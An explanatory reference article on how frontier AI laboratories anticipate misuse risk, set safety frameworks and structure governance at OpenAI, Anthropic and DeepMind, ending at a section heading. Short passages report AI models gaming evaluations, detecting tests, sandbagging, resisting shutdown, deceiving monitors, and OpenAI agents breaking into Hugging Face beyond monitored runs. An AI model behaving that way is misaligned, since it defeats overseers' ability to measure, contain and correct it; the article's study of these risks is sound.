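# How AI laboratories anticipate misuse and safety risks and carry early concerns forward

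## What early foresight about AI risk means and what makes it last

Frontier AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. They also employ people who try to work out how a later model might do serious harm and what the company should have ready by then. Foresight here means organised work to identify harms and prepare for them before they happen.

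Noticing a risk is easier than keeping attention on it. A researcher can see a danger clearly, convince a few colleagues and then change jobs. The company can put the matter off for a quarter to meet a launch date, then put it off again. An early concern lasts only if the company has arrangements that keep working when the people who first cared about it have left or are busy with something else.

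### The basic terms

Many of the abilities that make a model valuable also make it dangerous. These are usually called dual-use capabilities, and biology is the standard example. In a post on preparing for future capabilities in biology, OpenAI wrote that reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments drive progress but could also help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats. Switching from one use to the other can take very little work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial modifications to a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.

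Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a model to cause harm, as when a criminal group has one write malicious code. Misalignment risk is the risk that the model itself acts against what its developer or user intends. People who test models are familiar with a mild case, in which a model finds a loophole in an evaluation and gets a high score without doing the task. A company can prepare for misuse by studying what people know, what they lack, and which materials they can buy. To prepare for misalignment, it has to allow for a model that can tell a test from real use, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common.

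A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses. A safety framework is a company's written policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

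METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

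In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why acting early is hard. He argued that while a technology is young and society could still control it, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

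*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only after companies have sold it at scale and people have built habits around it. This widespread adoption also creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

General AI models fit this pattern well. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so a laboratory may learn what a model can do only after training it. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people already use leading systems every week. A company also loses control of a model as soon as it publishes the weights, the numerical values that determine the model's behaviour, because it cannot recall them.

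Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A laboratory's managers face a similar choice, made harder because money spent on preventing a harm that never occurs looks like waste in the accounts, even if the precaution prevented it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and argues that strength in one can offset weakness in the other. Engineers could not fully calculate how a nuclear plant or an airliner might fail, but a fairly small number of technically competent organisations ran these systems. They built precaution into equipment, training and daily routine, with several layers of protection so that one failure did not become a catastrophe. In the early 1970s biologists halted some experiments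 that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article's hard cases include technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities, such as artificial intelligence.

Frontier laboratories fall somewhere between the two groups. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few places to apply precautions, as with reactors, but the finished model's uses are very diffuse. This is a strong argument for companies to take precautions themselves, before release. Aviation had advantages that the laboratories lack, though. Airlines and regulators learned from years of operating standardised aircraft, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. AI companies replace their models quickly and face competitive pressure to put speed ahead of caution.

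Collingridge relied less on prediction than readers of his dilemma tend to assume. Genus and Stirling list remedies from his work that include keeping options open, improving controllability, managing entrenchment and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. For a laboratory, that might mean giving access to a model through its own servers, where it can withdraw the model if it has misjudged the risks, before it considers publishing the weights.

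### The path of one concern through a laboratory

The concern that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon begins with a person, perhaps a biologist on a testing team who notices that a model is good at explaining why an experiment failed. At this point the concern is an opinion, and people in a busy company can forget it as easily as any other.

The next step is a threat model, a description of who could cause the harm, by which steps, and what the AI adds. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test. One of Meta's scenarios is more useful to a tester because it describes small groups of people with low or moderate skill reliably carrying out complex laboratory procedures. This detail changes what counts as evidence, since a model passing a biology exam shows little about whether an untrained person could do the practical work with its help. OpenAI notes that access to laboratories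 and sensitive materials also remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. OpenAI's threat models are approved by its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews safety evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI set its threshold at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

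Assessing a given model for this risk takes money, so what a laboratory knows depends partly on how much it was willing to spend. The most direct method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. According to METR, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Comprehensive studies are rare because they are expensive and because law and ethics limit what researchers may try. Bengio and colleagues interpret the existing studies as a sign that AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, but say larger studies are needed to confirm this.

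A team must be responsible for the result. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of the companies' published documents, describes two reports at OpenAI. A capability report covers what the model can do, and a safeguards report covers whether the planned protections reduce the risk enough. At Anthropic, subject experts draft recurring Risk Reports, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve. Other industries often separate these duties more sharply through the Three Lines Model, in which operating teams are responsible for risks, a risk function challenges those teams, and internal audit checks both.

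Then a review applies the evidence to an actual release, sometimes in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's findings on biology show how concern can grow from one model to the next. The company first judged that its o1-preview model could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. Later it described a research tool as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. By mid-2025 it expected coming models to reach High. Fortune (2025) reported that warning after OpenAI executives had spoken to Axios. Several companies released models that year with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as over a threshold because the company cannot rule out that it is. It is the nearest thing in the field to a practical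 answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since it lets a company act before it has proof.

Finally, a body above management checks the review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide and may accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee has visibility into the process. Anthropic gives part of this role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can ask for external review and approves the choice of reviewer.

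This order is simplified, since a company may hire a team before it has a threat model, or set a threshold before anyone knows how to measure it.

### Six questions

Published schemes for managing AI risk already exist. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) has four components, from identifying risks to governing them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers five stages, from planning to mitigation. Both describe how an organisation should handle a risk. The six questions below are narrower and test whether a concern has become part of the institution or still depends on particular people. They were written for this reference, and no company has agreed to be judged by them.

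1. *Has the company written it down?* Many concerns fail here: Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Writing does not make a rule permanent either. Anthropic's framework stood at version 2.2 in METR's list of December 2025 and, according to Samadi, had reached version 3.3 by the following May.

2. *Does a named person or team own it?* A committee that discusses a risk twice a year among twenty others does not own it. An owner has to answer for it when the work does not get done.

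3. *What observation triggers action?* Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's count contain capability thresholds. A trigger also needs a standard for the response, and this is often the vaguer half. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the direction of the company's misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

4. *Does it have a budget?* That means staff and computing time as well as money. METR identifies nine elements that the frameworks have in common, and a budget is not one of them.

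5. *Who can stop the work?* Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. A condition is weaker than a person with the authority to enforce it, so the useful answer is a name or an office.

6. *Who checks independently?* All twelve frameworks have some provision for accountability, but METR counts stated intentions here, and internal oversight as well as external. A checker who sees only what management selects adds little.

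The six answers depend on one another. If a threshold has no budget behind it, no one will run the test that could show it has been crossed. An owner who can neither stop a launch nor reach someone who can is in practice an adviser. Counting the good answers out of six would therefore be misleading, because one missing piece can make the rest ineffective.

### What the evidence can support

Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from the companies. Their frameworks and model reports are useful, and candid in places, but the companies choose what goes into them. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that evaluators of biological and chemical risk report results in varying detail or withhold them because the subject is sensitive. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, but according to Samadi,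 it means a reader may see the outcome without all the evidence that led to it.

Companies' accounts of their own history need particular care. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model. It added that it had published its first framework well before its models approached such levels, so that it could plan ahead. The framework is dated 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), which supports the claim about timing, but the date does not show whether the framework changed any decision the company would otherwise have made.

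Leaks, former employees and incident reports fill some of the gaps, but each is biased in its own way. A leaked document shows what one person chose to copy. Former employees know how decisions were really made, but some left because they lost an argument about one. Incident reports give the most detail about how a safeguard performed under strain, but they exist only where something went wrong and somebody noticed, so outsiders can find much less evidence about safeguards that worked.

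A clean record is weak evidence too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that, in nuclear power, even decades without a disaster may be too short a time to show that people have managed a rare and catastrophic risk well. Frontier laboratories have had safety frameworks only since 2023. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to increase transparency and set up a reporting infrastructure that would generate evidence from frontier developers. Until they do, a published rule is good evidence of what a company was prepared to promise, but much weaker evidence of what its staff did when the rule was inconvenient.

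## Founding commitments and who controls the company

The earliest safety promises at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were about ownership and control, and were made years before anyone had written a safety framework. The founders of all three companies feared that powerful AI would end up with people who had the wrong incentives. They looked for legal arrangements that would still bind the company when large sums of money or new managers gave it reasons to behave differently.

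### DeepMind and Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

The terms became public only in 2019, when Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work) that DeepMind might build. On paper this was a strong safeguard, because Google would have owned DeepMind without controlling its most important product. But Google never named the board's members. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes an early meeting at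 SpaceX, after which Musk concluded that the board was not serious.

DeepMind's leaders then spent several years negotiating with Google for independence through a separate legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. They argued that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead.

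The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards they were asking their owner to give up something it had paid for, while relying on it for computing power and money to cover heavy losses. Nobody outside the two companies had the standing to enforce the original promise. The gap remains, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists as still unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

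### OpenAI's changes of legal form

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became public in a lawsuit between them. In December 2015, they and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit, with no shareholders to satisfy.

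OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a non-profit in Delaware. The choice of state mattered because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as the beneficiary.

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The clause addresses a real danger that two careful developers will each cut corners for fear of the other. However, OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help, and people who founded a company because they distrusted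 other developers are unlikely to judge rivals generously. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. It also predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. They did, although by 2023 OpenAI was also citing competition as a reason.

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary of its non-profit that could take investment and pay returns up to a cap. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and anything beyond it would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it. When the interests of investors and the mission conflicted, only members without a stake could vote. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

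On 17 November 2023 four of the six members of OpenAI's board, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had clear legal authority to do so, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat or vote on the board. But they gave almost no further explanation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board stepped down. Many of the staff also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and of the four directors who had dismissed him only D'Angelo kept his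 seat.

Sam Altman's dismissal and return as OpenAI's chief executive are weak evidence that a safety-minded board cannot restrain a successful company. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, which suggests that it knew little about the company it controlled. The board also had no public case for the dismissal and no settled successor. The episode does show that the power to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if most of the staff will leave with him.

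By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to end the non-profit's supervisory role. Because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, and she worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan. The non-profit would keep control, and the for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI would also remove the caps on returns. On 28 October 2025 Jennings announced that she would not object to this recapitalisation, subject to conditions.

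Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the non-profit's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create most other kinds of share that carry a vote on directors. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The non-profit also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

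These rights have two weaknesses. First, they last only as long as the non-profit holds a special class of stock, which its own board may decide to give up. The non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. That gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the non-profit's expense and consider going to court, but the memorandum contains no veto. Second, Delaware required only that, within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors not sit on the company's board, so the rest may supervise a company they also direct.

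The Charter has survived, but with less protection than the mission. OpenAI agreed that the company would publish it and use its principles, but the memorandum's list of changes that need the non-profit's approval does not mention the Charter.

### Anthropic and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders knew OpenAI's structure from working there. They left in 2020, as The Straits Times recounts in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and started Anthropic the following year. They expected models to become far more capable as companies spent more on training, and they wanted leaders they trusted to take the dangers seriously.

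Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, states that directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty protects directors who put safety first but seldom forces them to do so. Under Delaware law, only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balance, so a member of the public who thinks the directors got it wrong has no claim. OpenAI's directors now face a stricter rule on safety questions because they may not balance these interests at all.

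Anthropic's more original device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell. They use it to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under Anthropic's original plan, described in 2023, the Trust would start with one seat and reach a majority as time passed and the company raised money. The directors vote on the company's affairs, including who runs it. NDTV Profit points out in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to install directors who were willing to do so.

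The Trust formally elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, a majority, but the fourth seat comes with a condition. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors directly and other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard reported in *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, would sit on the committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors there. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and this exemption helps give a founder a say over the seat that gives the Trust its majority.

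The Trust has so far put four people on the board. It appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, followed in 2026. Kreps had left by early October 2026, when a writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three Trust directors and one vacancy. The other three seats were full, and the chief executive broke ties under the rules then in force, so the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest even if they had all agreed.

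The trustees' independence also depends on the jobs they may take after leaving the Trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and later left to become Anthropic's Chief Global Affairs Officer, as Anthropic announced. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee, but his move shows that a trustee who owns no shares can still have a career interest in staying on good terms with management.

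In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. The writer loops later examined the company's certificate of incorporation and did not find this override. Under the certificate, converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shares. Loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

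Going public changed which stockholders matter. The founders now jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most questions, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Other employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If that is correct, the company's insiders can overrule the body that is meant to check them, which outside investors cannot do alone.

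The founders' share can end. If the group that holds it includes fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares lapse, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would then have more say than any other single party in choosing the board. This makes sense as a way to bind the founders' successors, but while the founders remain, outsiders mostly have to trust them.

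### How the devices compare

| Device | Who can invoke it | Who can change it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Its members, whom Google never named | Google and DeepMind; after the sale, in practice Google | No publicly known decision |
| The Charter's clause on helping a safer rival | OpenAI | OpenAI | None known |
| The OpenAI non-profit's control of the company | The non-profit's board | The same board, with 21 days' notice to California for major changes | Dismissed Altman in 2023; he returned within five days |
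| Anthropic's Trust | The trustees, through the directors they elect | Founders and employees together, on the reading by thezvi | Has appointed directors; no public case of overruling management |

In every row, the people whom the device is meant to restrain have some part in changing it. OpenAI's non-profit is the only case in which outside officials with legal duties also have a part, and they have achieved the most durable result so far. The OpenAI board's removal of a chief executive lasted less than a week, while two attorneys general negotiated for a year and kept in place a non-profit that the company had planned to sideline.

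### Legal control and practical power

This history supports the view that control rights matter more than any other safeguard. A board can rewrite a safety framework, cut a research budget or dissolve a risk team, so whoever appoints the board decides whether they survive. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 illustrates this. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, and at the debut its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over the safety of its systems and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's public stockholders do not have the votes to remove the directors if they dislike that promise, as stockholders at most listed companies would.

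Freedom from investors allows Amodei to keep his promise but does not oblige him to. The founders' majority would protect a decision to hurry just as well.

Sceptics reply that real power lies with the people and firms a company cannot do without. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. That slightly overstates the case, since the non-profit's board did once remove the chief executive. But staff and Microsoft, who had no votes on the board, got the decision reversed, which arguably left the non-profit worse off than if it had never tried.

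Suppliers of computing power have a less visible influence. As part of its recapitalisation, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's larger commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, so the payments due within twelve months would slightly exceed a year of revenue at that rate. Anthropic must pay for much of the cloud capacity whether or not it uses it.

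Anthropic's suppliers Google and Amazon receive shares without general voting rights, and Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. But *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the Trust's directors withheld a profitable model for a year, Google could not vote against them, but the delay might put some of Google's funding at risk, and Anthropic would still have to pay for idle computers. Anthropic held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could probably afford such a delay once. It is much less certain that it could afford repeated delays while its competitors carried on.

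Both sides have a point because they are describing different kinds of decision. A change of legal form takes months and needs lawyers, regulators and formal consents, so a body with the right to refuse can hold out. Halting a model or removing a chief executive happens within days, and the board then needs staff who will keep working and enough money to absorb the loss. There is no public case of the OpenAI non-profit or Anthropic's Trust stopping a major model against management's wishes. If the Trust tried, it could face a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. But Anthropic's employees hold special voting shares and, if thezvi is right, could join the founders to overrule the Trust without threatening to resign.

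## Choosing which risks to prepare for

AI laboratories have to choose which risks to prepare for, because a future model might cause far more kinds of harm than they have teams to work on. An insurer can start from past losses, but a laboratory is preparing partly for harms that have not happened yet, so it needs another basis for deciding which risks to assign staff to.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

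One early attempt to supply such reasons began at a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. According to the Cambridge centre, they invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. Participants included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, who later helped found Anthropic, and Helen Toner, who later sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman.

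On the first day, after talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, small groups listed ways AI could be misused and then possible defences. Some participants met again the next day and voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable. The report appeared a year later and had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) derives possible attacks from general properties of AI systems. For example, anyone with a working system can run many copies of it, and a person who attacks through a machine can stay anonymous and far from the victim. The paper uses short stories to show where these properties might lead, though not as definitive forecasts. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same make that a government ministry uses.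 The robot follows the ministry's own machines inside and cleans alongside them until it recognises the finance minister. Such a story helps planners because it breaks the attack into abilities, such as navigation and face recognition, whose progress researchers can track.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only deliberate attacks using technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It excluded mass unemployment and competition between developers that erodes safety, although it described such threats as real and urgent.

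They advised researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let possible misuse influence what they studied, and contact the people concerned when they could foresee a harmful application. They also recommended borrowing methods from computer security, such as red teaming, in which people attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues divided threats into digital, physical and political security, and included targeted propaganda among the political threats. Biological weapons were not one of their domains, though their appendix mentions biological engineering as another dual-use field from which AI researchers could learn. In 2025, OpenAI kept biology on its list of the most serious risks and dropped persuasion. This difference is a good reason to revisit any list of risks every year or two, even one written by experts.

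### Building a threat model

A scenario becomes a threat model once someone describes its parts in enough detail to test them. Spear phishing, a fraud that uses messages tailored to one victim, is a simple case that Brundage and colleagues discuss at length.

The actor might be a criminal who does not speak the victim's language, and the goal might be a password or a payment. The criminal has to pick a target worth robbing, find out whom the target knows, write a message that appears to come from one of those people, and make use of the reply. The research and writing used to take skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and sending many crude ones. AI weakens that trade-off by making both the research and the writing easier.

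A single phishing theft does little harm to society, so the severity of phishing depends on how many people attempt it, how often they succeed, and whether a stolen password gives access to something larger, such as a hospital's network. A laboratory could measure how quickly people write convincing messages with and without the model. It would learn much less from this test about how many criminals would attempt phishing or how well spam filters would block their messages.

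Which risks to prepare for depends heavily on which step holds the attacker back. OpenAI points out that basic information about nuclear weapon design is already public, but a would-be builder still lacks classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. A model that explained the public physics more clearly would therefore give the builder little extra help.

When the threat may come from the model itself, nobody knows its goal in advance, so OpenAI considers whether a misaligned model could cause the harm. Its staff can ask whether the model could complete the necessary tasks alone, whether monitors would catch it, and whether it has access to the systems it would need.

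Laboratory staff rarely know enough about pathogens or organised crime to fill in all these parts themselves. OpenAI consults academic researchers, independent specialists, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government. Specialists also wrote OpenAI's biological tests. The company's Safety Advisory Group approves the finished threat models.

OpenAI's own investigations add evidence of what attackers try. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups seeking to train other models on its models' outputs, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. But these investigations cover only people who used OpenAI's products and were caught. OpenAI accepts that experience with released models is mainly a guide to existing risks, and that a new kind of severe harm may need safeguards before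 it first occurs. Outside experts' judgement therefore matters most for new risks, where there is the least evidence to check it against.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five public criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework, for deciding which capabilities deserve the closest attention. If a capability's risk meets the criteria, OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category, measures it before each release the framework covers, and prepares safeguards in advance.

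The table applies the criteria to one risk that OpenAI kept and one that it removed. OpenAI published its conclusions but not its judgment on each criterion, so the last two columns are an interpretation.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | A model helps a novice to make a known biological agent | Influence campaigns are plausible, but a path from them to mass death is harder to trace |
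| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Tests cover each stage from idea to release | Researchers can measure changed opinions more easily than damage to a society |
| Severe | Death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A new agent could kill millions | Doubtful for most campaigns |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost, or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools such as those of 2021 | Many more people could make a weapon | Propaganda is old, but tailored conversation with millions of people is not |
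| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Deaths are irreversible | Usually gradual, though a country may be unable to rerun an election |

Biology is the strongest candidate because the possible harm is so large and specialists know the steps in making a weapon well, dividing them into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI tests whether a model can provide sensitive information at each stage and whether it can use tools directly, such as to order materials online. OpenAI groups chemical weapons with biological ones and uses the biological results as indicators for both. This suggests that it relaxes the measurability criterion somewhat when a danger is serious enough.

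A capability that could contribute to severe harm but does not meet the criteria can become a Research Category. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better tests for these, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The framework names five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test
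- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, resists shutdown and gathers resources for itself
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that monitor it
- nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting

OpenAI made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category in the same revision, although a model that speeds up AI research does not directly cause deaths. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities could arrive faster than people can find and control their risks. OpenAI can therefore track a capability that leads to harm only indirectly, which is relevant to the argument about persuasion.

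A laboratory that has identified a risk must still decide where to monitor for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was already tracking cyber capabilities and had warned in 2025 that a model might get past its containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI widened the monitoring and promised to revise its framework for rating capabilities. According to CNA, it was still using the framework's ratings in November, when it classed GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the higher of the two capability thresholds.

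### Persuasion leaves the framework and partly returns

OpenAI said in 2025 that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would rely on rules against using its models to manipulate political views, restrictions on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supported C2PA, a group that develops a technical standard for recording where digital content came from. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

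If persuasion were still a Tracked Category, a worrying enough test result could hold up a release until safeguards were ready, whereas usage restrictions and investigations mostly take effect after release. OpenAI also did not make persuasion a Research Category, which would have committed the company to developing better tests.

Later evidence weakened part of OpenAI's case. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These results make it hard to maintain that nobody can measure persuasion, or that AI adds nothing to what human campaigners could already do.

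The preprint does not establish how severe the harm could be. Persuading someone to donate is far less serious than causing thousands of deaths, and success in an experiment does not show that a campaign could sway a country where opponents are also campaigning. OpenAI's decision is still defensible, but only on the grounds of the size and speed of the harm. The case for at least a Research Category now looks strong.

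By the time the preprint appeared, OpenAI had included persuasion again, in a different document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four categories of risk. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It has set capability levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it.

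That argument has some merit, because an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and repetition, and testing the model alone reproduces none of them. But a company also needs to know roughly how persuasive a new model is before it can decide how much monitoring to pay for. The category probably returned more because of the law than because of any change of mind. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that framework still left out persuasion.

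### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose

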